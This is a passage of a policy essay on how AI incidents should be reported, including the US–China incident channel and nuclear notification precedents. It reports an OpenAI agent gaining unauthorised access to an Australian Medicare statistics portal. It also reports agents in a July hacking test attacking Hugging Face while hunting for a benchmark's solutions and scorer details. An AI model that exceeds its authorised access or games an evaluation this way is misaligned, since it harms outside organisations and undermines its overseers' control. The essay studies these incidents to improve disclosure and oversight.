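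Agencies could therefore report the cause of an incident separately from the method of attack. Intelligence agencies do something like this when they write a version of a report that people without clearance can read. Security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for sensitive but unclassified material. The October practices carry its most open label, TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone share them. An agency could send the cause to every frontier developer under a more restrictive label and publish the method once suppliers had fixed the flaw.

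Some causes are dangerous to disclose. If a particular sentence reliably made a popular model attack other systems, the agency would have to keep that sentence secret until the developer had retrained the model. But such secrecy should be exceptional and have an end date. NIST seems a more natural body than the agency to publish lessons from incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans for a group in which organisations would exchange them.

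### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

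| Period | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery in August | 44 to 74 days | Nobody noticed until OpenAI reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack |
| From discovery to the email of 10 September | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI notifies once it is confident, and admits it should have been faster |
| From the email to somebody acting on it | Unknown | OpenAI used a public mailbox |

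The first delay was the longest, whatever the exact date of discovery in August. OpenAI reviewed 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag material for people to examine. It started the review only because of the July attack, without which Australia might never have heard about the breach. Monitoring the agent while it was running could have shortened the delay by at least six weeks. The portal's operator apparently missed the breach as well.

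OpenAI had more control over the second delay. The extra week of checking may have mattered, because organisations often delete security logs after 90 days. If the portal's operator did so, it had only six days after the email arrived to save its earliest records of the agent. The week may not have seemed important in August, when the access was already about two months old.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". A parliamentary hearing followed in October. The mailbox was a strange choice because Australia's national cyber security centre takes reports at any hour, and a risky one if many people could read the messages.

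Governments make this mistake easier when their contact details are hard to find. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher found some of CISA's own access keys in a public repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem in May when a reporter asked about it. CISA and four allied agencies now recommend that software suppliers:

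- publish a contact address in a standard file on their website
- keep these reports separate from customer support
- acknowledge each report, ideally within two or three business days.

Government departments could follow the same advice. CISA also recommends publishing reporting instructions in several prominent places, which would help a developer that has just discovered its agent in an unfamiliar system.

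### Immediate notice or confident notice

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied that the company already contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident. He did not offer a deadline, but said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He also said OpenAI would support reporting rules in law and, eventually, international standards.

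Lehane's promise does not limit how long the company may take to become confident. He has a point that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to be told of an incident at once, but a developer can satisfy both by reporting in stages.

How sure the developer should be before it sends the first warning depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the incident is real, H the loss the victim avoids by hearing now instead of after further checks, and C the cost of a false alarm. Warning now is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

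p > C/(C + H)

Suppose a false alarm costs the victim $2,000 in staff time and an early warning of a real incident would save it $38,000. The developer should send the warning if there is more than a 5% chance that the incident is real. If an early warning would save only $2,000, the threshold rises to 50%.

These figures are invented, but checking some logs usually takes little work, so the threshold for telling a victim's technical staff should often be well below what most people would call confidence. The victim can look at its own records, so it may also settle the question faster than the developer could. False alarms do more harm, though, if there are so many that staff stop reading the warnings.

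The threshold for a warning between heads of government should be much higher than for other warnings, because a mistaken one could itself cause a crisis. This could happen if Washington told Beijing that American AI agents might be inside a Chinese power grid and turned out to be wrong.

A government that sets a reporting deadline also has to say when the reporting period begins. Under the American law on critical infrastructure, the 72-hour period begins when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Singapore could start the period when a developer reasonably believes that its agent has entered somebody else's system, even if the developer does not yet know why.

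### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023, at a meeting between their presidents in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that at a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

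The channel was on the agenda again when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. On 26 September, the two governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

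The published accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference is probably symbolic, since US agencies now use "super intelligence" for all AI. It would matter if one side took the term to mean only the most advanced systems, because that side might then think the agreement does not cover accidents with simpler ones.

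A larger difficulty is that a good explanation of an accident could include details of how an American company trains its models, which the US government may not want to share. Trump, talking about the technology rather than accidents, told reporters that the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included promises of greater cooperation on AI and of a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes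 that the White House had not yet published its own account.

The November meeting showed that both leaders wanted to keep talking, but they apparently did not settle how the channel would work. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, so the dispute that derailed the talks in 2024 was still active. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

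### What a working channel needs

A telephone line between two capitals is easy to install, but it needs some agreed rules and someone to answer it.

| Requirement | Why the channel needs it | Position after the November meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of "incident" | Otherwise each side decides for itself whether a stolen model or a market crash counts | Not announced |
| A threshold | Minor events could otherwise hide the serious ones | Not announced |
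| Named staff | Someone has to understand a technical message at any hour | Not announced |
| Domestic reporting | A government can't pass on what a company has not told it | Mostly voluntary in the US; split among several agencies in China |
| A way to show that an act was unintended | The victim may otherwise assume the explanation is a cover story | Not announced |

Experts interviewed by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

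Triolo's threshold seems better, because a victim can misread an intrusion even when it has done no damage. The number of messages would also be manageable. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. That half amounts to about one case a week worldwide, and few would concern China. Even if the true number is several times higher, a small office could handle the messages.

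Technical staff could handle most of these messages without involving anyone senior. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The two governments could agree on a short list of such systems in advance, although neither will want to tell the other exactly where its own are.

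Domestic reporting is the most urgent requirement. If the June breach had hit a Chinese portal and the channel had already existed, the US government would have had nothing to send for at least 44 days, because OpenAI did not know about the breach. After that, the government would have relied on OpenAI to report it voluntarily. Lee and Hedlin describe a different problem in China, where the government has plenty of power over companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical ability. Many of the leading experts work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

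### Showing that an act was unintended

An apology is weak evidence that an intrusion was accidental, because a government caught attacking another would probably also call it an accident. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If attackers and honest governments are equally likely to claim an accident once the victim complains, the claim should not change the ministry's estimate.

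A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing. Suppose a government would send one after 40% of accidents, but after only 2% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. The probability that the intrusion was deliberate is then:

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 0.05

The percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that waiting for a complete explanation can make the explanation harder to believe when it arrives.

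The government would then have to decide how much evidence it could add without revealing secrets. The table uses a hypothetical case in which the agents of July 2026 had broken into a foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face.

| Evidence | What it would help to show | What it could expose | Could the US share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, addresses and accounts the agents used | Which entries in the ministry's logs came from them | Very little | Yes, at once |
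| The fact that they were taking a hacking test | Why they were attacking anything | That the company runs such tests, which is public anyway | Yes, at once |
| The instructions for the test | That nobody had named the ministry as a target | Some of the test's design | Probably, with parts removed |
| Excerpts from the agents' reasoning | Why they chose the ministry | Unfixed flaws and methods of attack | After suppliers fix the flaws |
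| Full transcripts | That the excerpts are representative | The model's abilities and how it works through problems | Probably not, except to a trusted third party |
| Training records and model weights | Whether training made such behaviour likely | The company's most valuable secrets | No |

The first three items would cover most of what the ministry needs to know in the first days. The ministry could also check the explanation against what the agents had taken. The July agents were looking for solutions to a benchmark and information about its scorer, which a spy would be unlikely to look for in a ministry.

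None of this rules out a secret order to the agents. A government could write false instructions after the event and send those. A developer could make this harder by depositing a hash of each test's instructions with a neutral body before the test begins. The foreign ministry could then check that the instructions it received existed before the test. But an intelligence service that planned far enough ahead could deposit a hash of misleading instructions, so the hash would make the explanation more credible but would not prove it.

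The evidence in the table would help the victim much more than it would help other developers. A ministry mainly wants to know that the intrusion was unintended and has stopped, while developers want to know whether training caused it, which is covered by the evidence in the last row. A warning channel between governments therefore can't replace sharing causes within the industry.

### Two nuclear precedents

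In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create the same risk, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country.

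The word "unexplained" is the most useful part for AI, because it means a government must send the warning before knowing the cause. The duty to report strange signals would also be worth copying. If China detected an unfamiliar agent in a sensitive network, it could ask Washington about the agent before deciding that it was under attack.

The comparison fails partly because private companies own most AI agents and may not notice for months what the agents have done. In 1971 the two governments owned the weapons and had soldiers guarding them, so they could expect to learn of an accident quickly. Governments also routinely hack one another on purpose, whereas neither superpower had ever detonated a nuclear weapon on the other's territory. They will therefore be much more suspicious of a claim that an intrusion was accidental.

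The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and keep a contact point available at all times.

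Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the notifying state must give the accident's "assumed or established cause" as far as it is relevant to radiation crossing borders, and send further information as it becomes available. An AI agreement could use almost the same words, which would let a government pass on a developer's best guess as long as it was labelled as a guess. The convention also lets a state provide some information in confidence, while recipients can normally use the rest without restriction. A similar rule for AI would suit incidents in which the cause is safe to publish but the method of attack is not.

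An AI incident can be harder to trace to its source than a reactor accident. Any country with the right instruments can measure radiation, and the wind helps to show where it came from. An AI agent can enter through a rented server in a third country and leave no sign of who was running it, so a government that says nothing is less likely to be found out. A reactor accident is also unlikely to look like an attack, so the convention did not need a way to show that an event was unintended.

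The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report a release across borders that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, but it does not define the phrase. An AI agreement that referred only to "significant" incidents would leave even more room for argument, because radiation can at least be compared with agreed safety limits. There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA to pass warnings on, so a country without its own channel to the US or Chinese government would still depend on a company finding the right address to send a warning to.
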